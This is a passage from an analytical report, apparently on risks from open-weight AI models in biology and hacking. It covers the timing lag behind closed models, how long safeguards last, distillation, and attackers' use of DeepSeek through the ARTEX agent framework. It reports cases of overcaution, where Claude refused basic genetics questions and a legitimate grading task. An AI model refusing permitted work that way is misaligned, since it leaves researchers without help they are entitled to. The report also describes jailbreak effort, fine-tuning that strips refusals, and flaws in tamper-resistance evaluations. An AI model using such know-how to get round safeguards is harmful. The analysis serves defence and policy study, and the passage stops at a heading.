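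Even the difficulty of obtaining materials can change. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) cites research showing that protein-design models can weaken this screening. The same research found that the screening can be improved if its operators get an early warning and a way to test it. This suggests that delaying a model's release could be useful in biology, provided somebody uses the time to fix the defences.

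### Controlled access and its critics

If refusals don't apply and excluded data can be added back, the remaining option is to control who gets the model or the data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposes a managed-access framework, listed in its *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. Developers would sort tools by risk, offer different levels of access to different users, and check that applicants are legitimate.

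OpenAI already offers trusted access to GPT-Rosalind, a closed model for the life sciences that it introduced in April 2026. In May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access for selected groups working on biological defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists an American national laboratory and the vaccine initiative CEPI among the first partners, along with groups that use the model for DNA screening. Universities, non-profits and small companies can apply. Google DeepMind also plans to offer trusted access to its specialised science models through a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to Hindustan Times.

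These companies have servers, lawyers and staff to vet applicants. A university group that publishes a model alongside a paper usually has none of these. Some researchers still restrict access on a smaller scale. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a defensive use of Evo 2. The project's developers keep their code and data private and review each request for access. Epoch AI likewise removed the details of safeguards from its public database and shares them on request. But restricting access to an addition to Evo 2 has a limited effect when anyone can download Evo 2 itself.

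Trump and colleagues want a pause before release, which they call an embargo window. It would begin when tests show that a model has a specific worrying capability. Outside auditors, public-health agencies and DNA-screening experts would then get access to the model, and the pause would end when they had completed a defined piece of work, such as an updated screening system. An American executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days for voluntary government access to new models in cybersecurity. A fixed 30 days would be too short here, because judging a biological risk can take weeks or months.

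They also want evaluators to consider what a model could do after training on more data, as well as what it can do when tested. The Evo 2 studies support this. The initial tests correctly showed that the model was bad at human viruses, but not how long it would stay bad once other people had the weights.

Restricting the data would address the cause more directly, but it is hard to decide which data to restrict. Trump and colleagues point out that large collections of genomes may add to dangerous capabilities even if the genomes come from unregulated organisms, and Wei and colleagues' finding about Evo 2's internal representations supports this. Restrictions would probably work better for new measurements than for sequences that laboratories around the world already hold.

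Scientists have reason to be wary of such restrictions. Trump and colleagues favour the embargo but warn that it could let a company protect its market position, or create a hierarchy in which well-connected institutions get the best tools. Laboratories in the regions most exposed to outbreaks might be left out. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) presents the model's first year as a success for open and collaborative science.

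Researchers already complain about the safeguards on chat models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist says that Claude has refused to explain basic terms in genetics. In a small test, a colleague graded several models' reports on a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the task on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The test used only one question and one grader, so it can't rank the models, but it does show that clumsy refusals give honest researchers a reason to switch to models without monitoring.

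Any control would also have to apply before a model's weights are released. Evo 2's weights were public in February 2025, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) appeared in *Nature* a little over a year later, too late for the journal to stop the model from spreading. Only the developers, their institutions or their funders could have done that.

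## Experiments on how long safeguards hold

The lag limits how long safeguards on a closed model can last, but someone may break them much sooner. The developer can then repair them, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model's safeguards therefore have to be in the weights from the start and survive attempts to train them away.

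### Breaking a closed model

UK AISI's experts test safeguards by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

UK AISI tested how long it took to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break, with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. Between the two releases, several companies had added further layers of protection, such as classifiers.

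That comparison covers only two systems, possibly from different companies, so it can't establish a trend. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In a public contest, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. UK AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

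How long safeguards hold also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Safeguards against hacking misuse may have improved since then. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the AISI team Davies leads needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the earlier figures for biology, though it is one result for one model.

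Other closed models seem to have weaker safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it attacked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

Expert hours may also become a poor measure of what an attack requires, because programs can do more of the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, automated attacks can involve thousands of prompts, so a developer that keeps records has a good chance of noticing them.

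### What a repair is worth

A safeguard that resists attack for only a few hours can still limit misuse during the four to seven months by which AISI estimates open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. This is because a jailbreak helps only the people who know about it, and only until the developer fixes the weakness. Joint testing by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in biological safeguards, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and AISI helped the companies fix weaknesses of this kind.

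If a developer finds and closes every jailbreak within a week, an attacker who wants to use the model throughout a four-month lag needs about 17 jailbreaks. At 10 minutes each, finding them takes less than three hours. At seven hours each, it takes about 120 hours of an expert's time, and the developer may ban the attacker's account at any point.

This protection works much better against someone who needs help for months than against someone who needs a single answer, because a later repair can't undo an answer already given. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who had up to 39 laboratory sessions, are an example of the first kind. UK AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable jailbreak. Novices can copy a published jailbreak, but the developer can easily find it too.

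With open weights, an attacker has to remove the safeguards only once. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, but that ratio understates the difference over long use. In the example above, the attacker has to break the closed model 17 times and the open-weight model once, so the closed model takes about 250 times as much effort in total.

### Why refusals are shallow

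A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage, when it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. It changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities.

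Further fine-tuning can undo refusals quickly because it only has to change how the model responds to a type of request, not teach it any chemistry or biology. People can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the best closed models on hacking must therefore rest mainly on comparisons with other models, such as GPT-5.5.

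GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, although it refused none of SaferAI's tasks. It resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. But it refuses mainly when a request has an openly malicious purpose, and SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the exploit-writing exercises that it completed for CAISI without refusing.

A host can add some protection by running a separate filter alongside a model. Mistral, a French AI company, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host's filter does not prevent misuse of copies that people run privately.

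### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating attacks during training. One part of the procedure runs an attack meant to restore the harmful behaviour, while another adjusts the weights to make that attack fail.

These methods have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text. TAR, a well-known method, also made models considerably less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

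*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found a further weakness in TAR and a newer method called SEAM. With the safeguards in place, harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised this to between 16% and 97%, depending on the case. The developers of these defences had prepared for fine-tuning, but the harmful knowledge was still in the weights, and other kinds of attack could reach it.

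The same paper introduces a defence called ART, which simulates one of these other attacks during training. ART lowered the success rate in every setting, and adding it to TAR gave some protection against both kinds of attack. But no defence in the study returned the success rate to its level before the attacks. The paper concludes that lasting protection will probably require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

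### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep language models from learning biology that someone might use to cause harm. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text, and for the others the researchers first filtered out documents about that kind of biology.

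The researchers began with a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything else, which removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents for the final stage and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so the extra computing gives developers little reason not to filter.

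O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions about topics such as altering viruses, which serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. The public version of this test is easy to game, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version they didn't show the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

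They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, under more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, the best of the older methods. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

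The researchers saw no loss of ability in subjects other than biology, or in common-sense reasoning and reading. But they left virology and medical genetics out of their checks on general ability because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had filtered out. A virologist would presumably find the filtered models less useful.

The filtered models' main weakness was that they could still use information left out of their training if it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but only until the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

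| Defence | Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | fails early | holds | fails |
| Filtering | holds for 10,000 steps | fails | fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | holds for 10,000 steps | holds | fails |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the answer may not need the model. This is a fair point about a single fact in a single abstract, but it is less reassuring for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where most of the work is finding and combining the right passages. Current open-weight models can also search the web, so an attacker may not have to know which papers to supply.

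The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about hazardous biology. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts during fine-tuning, but it was not convincingly better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

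### How much resistance filtering really gives

In December 2025 UK AISI, which had helped produce these results, called them early evidence and said it was still unclear how targeted and effective filtering could be in practice. The filtered models were small. GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many parameters, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science that the filter leaves in. The unfiltered model was also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it got half the questions right on the public test, only slightly more than it would have got by always choosing the longest answer.

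In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* raised a more basic objection. It used the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found a method that takes little compute and makes the unfiltered model appear about as resistant to fine-tuning as the filtered one. The method changes the model's parameterization, the particular set of numbers that represents what the model computes.

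A toy example shows how this is possible. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it multiplies by 1. With a = b = 1, it does exactly the same. But a small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to

a² + b²,

which is about 100 for the first pair of weights and 2 for the second. The second version learns about 50 times more slowly at the same training settings, although no user could tell the two apart. A model may therefore seem resistant because its weights respond slowly to a particular form of training, and an attacker who trains it differently may have much less trouble.

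The paper concludes that, after allowing for this, filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. That doesn't overturn O'Brien and colleagues' other finding, that the filtered models lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning, because the dispute is about how hard it is to put the knowledge back. The paper also notes that leaving out a set of documents doesn't remove related knowledge that could help the model learn their contents. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had found that Evo 2 held useful information about human viruses even though its developers had excluded them from its training data.

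*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by also training the model, during pretraining, to get worse at predicting text on the subject to be suppressed. The experiments used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker had to train it on over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the models somewhat worse at predicting text on subjects they were supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models got larger.

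The result is promising, but Glarou and Jaggi also measure resistance by the amount of fine-tuning, so the October objection may apply to their work. Their method acts directly on the weights and could make the weights slow to train without making the knowledge harder to teach with a better training method. There is also no obvious reason it would stop a model from using information in the prompt.

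Even a real 20-fold increase might not require much computing. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. Twenty times as much would take the same chips about two weeks. Finding enough good text could be harder than paying for the chips, because an attacker would need 6 billion tokens (20 times 300 million), and that much writing may not exist on a narrow and dangerous subject.

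### Protection after the lag ends

Measures built into an open-weight model can still provide some protection after it catches up with closed models, but refusal training provides very little. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. If an open-weight model matches a closed one in general ability but lacks its knowledge of dangerous biology, the closed model's safeguards still restrict access to that knowledge. They work best against people who can't fine-tune the open model and don't know which documents to give it.

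That protection may not last, because once one person has restored the knowledge by fine-tuning and published the result, a novice can download it as easily as the original. A filtered model's resistance is therefore best measured by how much effort the most skilled person willing to share the result would need. In experiments so far, restoring the knowledge has taken days or weeks of computing plus the work of collecting data, although nobody has tried it on a filtered model the size of GLM-5.3.

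Filtering is also less suited to hacking, because hacking shares so much knowledge with programming, and outsiders can't easily check whether filtering has worked. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems, from filtering training data to monitoring models after release. They want developers to publish their methods and evaluations along with their weights.

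## Why the lag is as long as it is

Developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than their closed rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and OpenAI spent even more. This difference probably explains most of the lag, but not why it is only several months.

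### Computing power

Most of what AI companies spend on computing goes to experiments that show which methods work. A follower can skip some of the failed experiments, and it trains later, when better methods need less computing to reach the same result. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its speculative guess is that OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI previewed four months before R1 came out, took ten times as many. Moonshot says training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor.

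A simple model shows how a gap in computing becomes a gap in time. Suppose the closed developer always has r times as much computing power as the follower. Suppose also that what each can achieve grows by a factor g every year, because budgets grow and methods improve. The follower then reaches the closed developer's level after

T = ln r / ln g

years. If budgets quadruple and methods become three times as efficient each year, g is 12, and a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of about 11 months. These growth rates are only illustrative, and a company's total budget is a rough guide to what goes into any one model. But most estimates of the lag fall between four and eight months, so on these numbers followers must be making up some of the difference in another way.

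### Published methods and staff

Researchers learn rivals' methods from papers and gossip, and carry methods with them when they change jobs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite having little public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1.

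Closed developers benefit from this too, since they read the papers that open-weight developers publish. Fortune (2026) reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the programming tool Cursor, built one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Staff also move in both directions. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, but Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Even a follower that understands a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI supposes this takes three months, during which the leader moves on. It doubts copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

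Sharing research may reduce the followers' disadvantage. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that many Chinese developers build on their peers' innovations. If they repeat fewer of one another's experiments as a result, comparing a single company's budget with Anthropic's exaggerates the disadvantage.

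### Training the same model further

A follower can move faster if it doesn't need a new base model. GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base, and Z.ai's model card attributes every gain to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2's weights, though it may have started the extra training earlier. Z.ai also reports gains outside hacking. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

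Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on tasks that a program can check. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that this can quickly build on a weak initial skill. The model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model to imitate. If it almost never succeeds, the developer can generate many attempts and train first on the few good ones, which works but wastes computing.

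Hacking ability seems to depend a good deal on deliberate training, as well as on programming ability. Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, whereas Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model for it. In Z.ai's own table, Kimi K3 matches GLM-5.3 on several programming tests, such as Terminal Bench 2.1 (88.3 against 88.2), but is far behind it on ExploitBench. A developer who builds a good programming model may therefore not get a good hacking model unless they choose to add that training.

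Agent software can also close part of a gap. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo gave five open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.7 four versions of one well-known flaw, ranging from readable source code to a deliberately scrambled program. Running only in Anthropic's Claude Code, four of the five open-weight models did much worse than Opus. The fifth, GLM-5.1, matched Opus, even though it had the same base as GLM-5, which was one of the four. Most of the gap closed when Iozzo added software that organised the analysis, though he tested only one flaw.

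### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so what people now call distillation is simpler. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, filters the answers, and trains its own model to predict them. The most useful answers include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers of closed models usually hide.

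In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and use of software tools |
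| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, programming, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gets around the fact that the original reasoning is hidden. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

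Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners. It did not publish this evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar claim, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's post. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary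 accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Z.ai was not on Anthropic's February list, but Anthropic has accused it since, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at Graphistry, which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, suggested the model might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

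### How many months it saves

Nobody seems to have measured how much distillation affects the lag. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to make a real difference, since Ai2's Olmo 3 used 20 billion in the comparable stage of training. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. He also doubts that distillation is a crucial factor for these companies, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

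Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can let a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less compute, but the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the compute savings were enormous on a mathematics benchmark but much smaller on graduate-level science questions. Distillation is evidently better at transferring a narrow skill than general ability.

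In the simple model above, a threefold saving would cut the tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold and the lag from 11 months to just under six. A twofold saving would cut the lag to about eight months. Distillation could therefore shorten the lag by three to five months, but that range depends on the assumed growth rates and on how Epoch AI's loose "several-fold" is interpreted.

Distillation may also be becoming less valuable. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that another model's answers mainly get a model started in a new subject, after which it needs a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning to learn from its own attempts. The strongest models are often not the best teachers, and he thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Beren largely agrees. Both have some reason to understate distillation's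 importance, since Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other models and Lambert builds open ones. Anthropic has a reason to overstate it, because it wants tighter controls on chip exports and says that distillation undermines them.

Kimi K3 is strong on general benchmarks but weak at writing exploits, and its training data may explain why. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model largely on Claude's answers. Those answers would contain little about exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests.

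The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may just not have trained Kimi K3 on exploits. The explanation also doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well. If Z.ai distilled that model from closed models with safeguards, it should lag further behind in hacking than overall, but CAISI found that it lags less. Even if The Decoder is right, blocking hacking answers did not keep the skill from open-weight models for long, since GLM-5.3 had it a month after Kimi K3 came out.

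### Whether withholding a model delays followers

Epoch AI lists restricted access as something that could make it harder for followers to keep up, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query. The blog Interconnected argues that restricting access to models such as Mythos or Fable would "not really" change much, because not every Chinese developer needs distillation. According to the blog, losing it would be a temporary setback that hurt independent companies most, since large technology firms have plenty of their own data. Moonshot and Z.ai are independent companies, so such a setback could still slow progress in the best open models for a while.

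Mythos Preview is the best available test of whether open-weight developers depend on querying the closed models they want to match, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. If they did, its abilities should have taken unusually long to reach open weights. GLM-5.3 came close to its rate of complete exploits in under five months. For earlier closed models, which were on general sale, AISI estimated a lag in hacking of four to seven months. GLM-5.3 is near the lower end of that range, so there is no sign that restricting access added to the delay.

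We can't tell from one case whether GLM-5.3 would have arrived sooner if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction had also weakened by the summer. Anthropic released Fable, which has the same underlying hacking abilities behind guardrails, and Fortune reports that researchers at Amazon found a way past them. Lambert's argument about timing covers Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but he allows that Fable could help later models, which would include GLM-5.3.

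After six months, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's reliability in long attacks. Lambert wrote in February that Claude was especially valuable for training other models to do work that takes many steps, so the restriction may have made more difference for long attacks. An equally possible explanation is that Z.ai concentrated on exploits because they are easier to check.

Late releases also make the measured lag shorter than the actual lag. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February, Fable came out 114 days later. On the evidence so far, restricted access protects people mainly by keeping attackers away from the closed model, and there is little reason to count on it to delay the next open one.

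Restriction might also widen the gap because a company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it for research. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable and expected them to become much larger within a few years.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of the lag are easy to misread because "behind" has two meanings. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published measurements are usually of the backward-looking gap, but the forward-looking gap can be much longer after a sudden jump by closed models.

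In May, Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios contrasts this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but that model's weak exploit results do little to refute him. Whether he was right depends on which lag he meant. GLM-5.3 is a better counterexample if he meant that matching Mythos Preview would take that long, because it came close on exploits in about three months. If he meant the backward-looking gap, his estimate has held up fairly well, since Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

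Lambert wrote in February that the most likely outcome "by far" was for open models to stay six to nine months behind. He expected them to keep closest in programming, where public code is plentiful and programs can check the results. In an April analysis of Chinese and American models, Epoch AI considered the gap unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making enough advanced chips in China. It was much less sure about the longer run. Epoch AI also quoted Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap might be widening. By June, Axios reports, Tang was predicting that Z.ai would probably have an open rival to Fable before the end of the year.

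Cloutier and colleagues find that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into eras, and in each era open models take about half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents it took 4.8 months if the era starts with Opus 4.5, or six if it starts with GPT-5.2. Another halving would bring the lag down to about three months or less, but that extends a trend with only three points, and they chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement. Lambert's steady lag is the safer forecast for general ability, but a poor one for a single skill such as writing exploits, which one developer can improve in a couple of months.

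Access to chips could lengthen or shorten the lag. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, which should increase their advantage. But Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the US Commerce Department is formally investigating whether firms such as Moonshot are obtaining advanced American chips. A new method as important as reasoning would probably lengthen the lag at first, then shorten it as others copied the method.

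The lag also depends on which companies keep publishing weights. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed, and Meta, once the leading open-weight developer, has wavered on whether to release its weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai also stopped, open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones even while Chinese models were catching up with American ones.

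## Which models malicious users are seen using

A short lag weakens the safeguards on closed models only if the people those safeguards stop switch to open-weight models. Showing this would require evidence of the same attacker trying a closed model, being refused or banned, and then continuing with an open-weight one. By November 2026, security companies had described many attackers who used open-weight models, but apparently had not documented all three steps for any of them.

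Attackers may pick an open-weight model for reasons unrelated to refusals. It may be cheaper, and running it privately leaves no records with a provider. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a hacker there can get DeepSeek's models more easily. Safeguards can also cause a switch that leaves no evidence, because an attacker who expects Claude to refuse may never try it.

How the attacker gets access to the model also matters. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to their models through their own servers, where they can keep records and close accounts. An attacker who uses DeepSeek's servers needs DeepSeek to tolerate the misuse or fail to notice it. Attackers take advantage of the weights being public only if they run the downloaded weights themselves or find another host that does.

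### The nearest case to a switch

A Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai used a DeepSeek model to look for targets and attack them with little supervision, according to a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the report to July 30, 2026. The hacker had also set up several other Chinese models, as well as Claude Code and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, both through a third-party proxy. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes is linked to the campaign.

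Unit 42 thinks controls on the Western models probably led the hacker to choose the most permissive one. That is plausible, but Unit 42 doesn't date the refusals or the ban, and the DeepSeek session it recovered is from May 7. If the hacker was already using DeepSeek before OpenAI refused anything, the refusals don't explain the choice. There is no sign that Claude refused anything, and the hacker's Claude Code history has only ten entries, nearly all of them checks that the connection worked. Unit 42 also says the light use of so many tools looks like someone comparing products.

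The hacker used DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own servers. Even if the hacker chose it because of refusals, the hacker was switching to a more permissive provider, and the switch would have worked just as well if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

The attacks that DeepSeek's model ran fully compromised none of their targets, while the hacker, working manually, took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 systems. Codex may have helped with the manual attacks. Unit 42 found signs of it in the folders where the hacker developed exploits, and notes that these folders match the successful campaigns, but no chat logs survive. The closed model may therefore have contributed more to the damage than the open-weight one.

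### Espionage with DeepSeek

A much larger campaign began on October 17. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security company CrowdStrike, attributes it to a hacking group linked to China. Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms, in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations. It also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes intrusions for which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence.

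The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. It ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation says it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the software did not limit the group to DeepSeek. Neither iTnews nor Help Net Security explains why the group chose DeepSeek or reports that a closed model had refused its requests.

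Price alone could explain why an attacker would choose DeepSeek over Claude. In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the token budget for AISI's long simulated attacks. Those attacks cost roughly $85 a run with Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, the intrusion would cost about $1,200 with Claude and $17 with DeepSeek. If all 200 targets took as many tokens, the totals would be about $240,000 and $3,400. A state-backed group could afford either, but it would have little reason to pay 70 times as much for work that DeepSeek's model can do.

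Other people have used ARTEX with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) links to an earlier case in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude agents against South Korean banks. Lehrman's *An Open Letter to the FBI* (2026) quotes an FBI notice of November 13 as saying that Chinese models are the most common on ARTEX users' machines. The letter also argues that ARTEX is secretly an American operation, so the quotation deserves little weight without the notice itself.

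ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. The program can no longer be recalled, so if attackers connect it to a hosted model, the company running that model may be the only one left that can cut them off. Attackers who use downloaded weights don't depend on such a company.

### The attack on Taiwan

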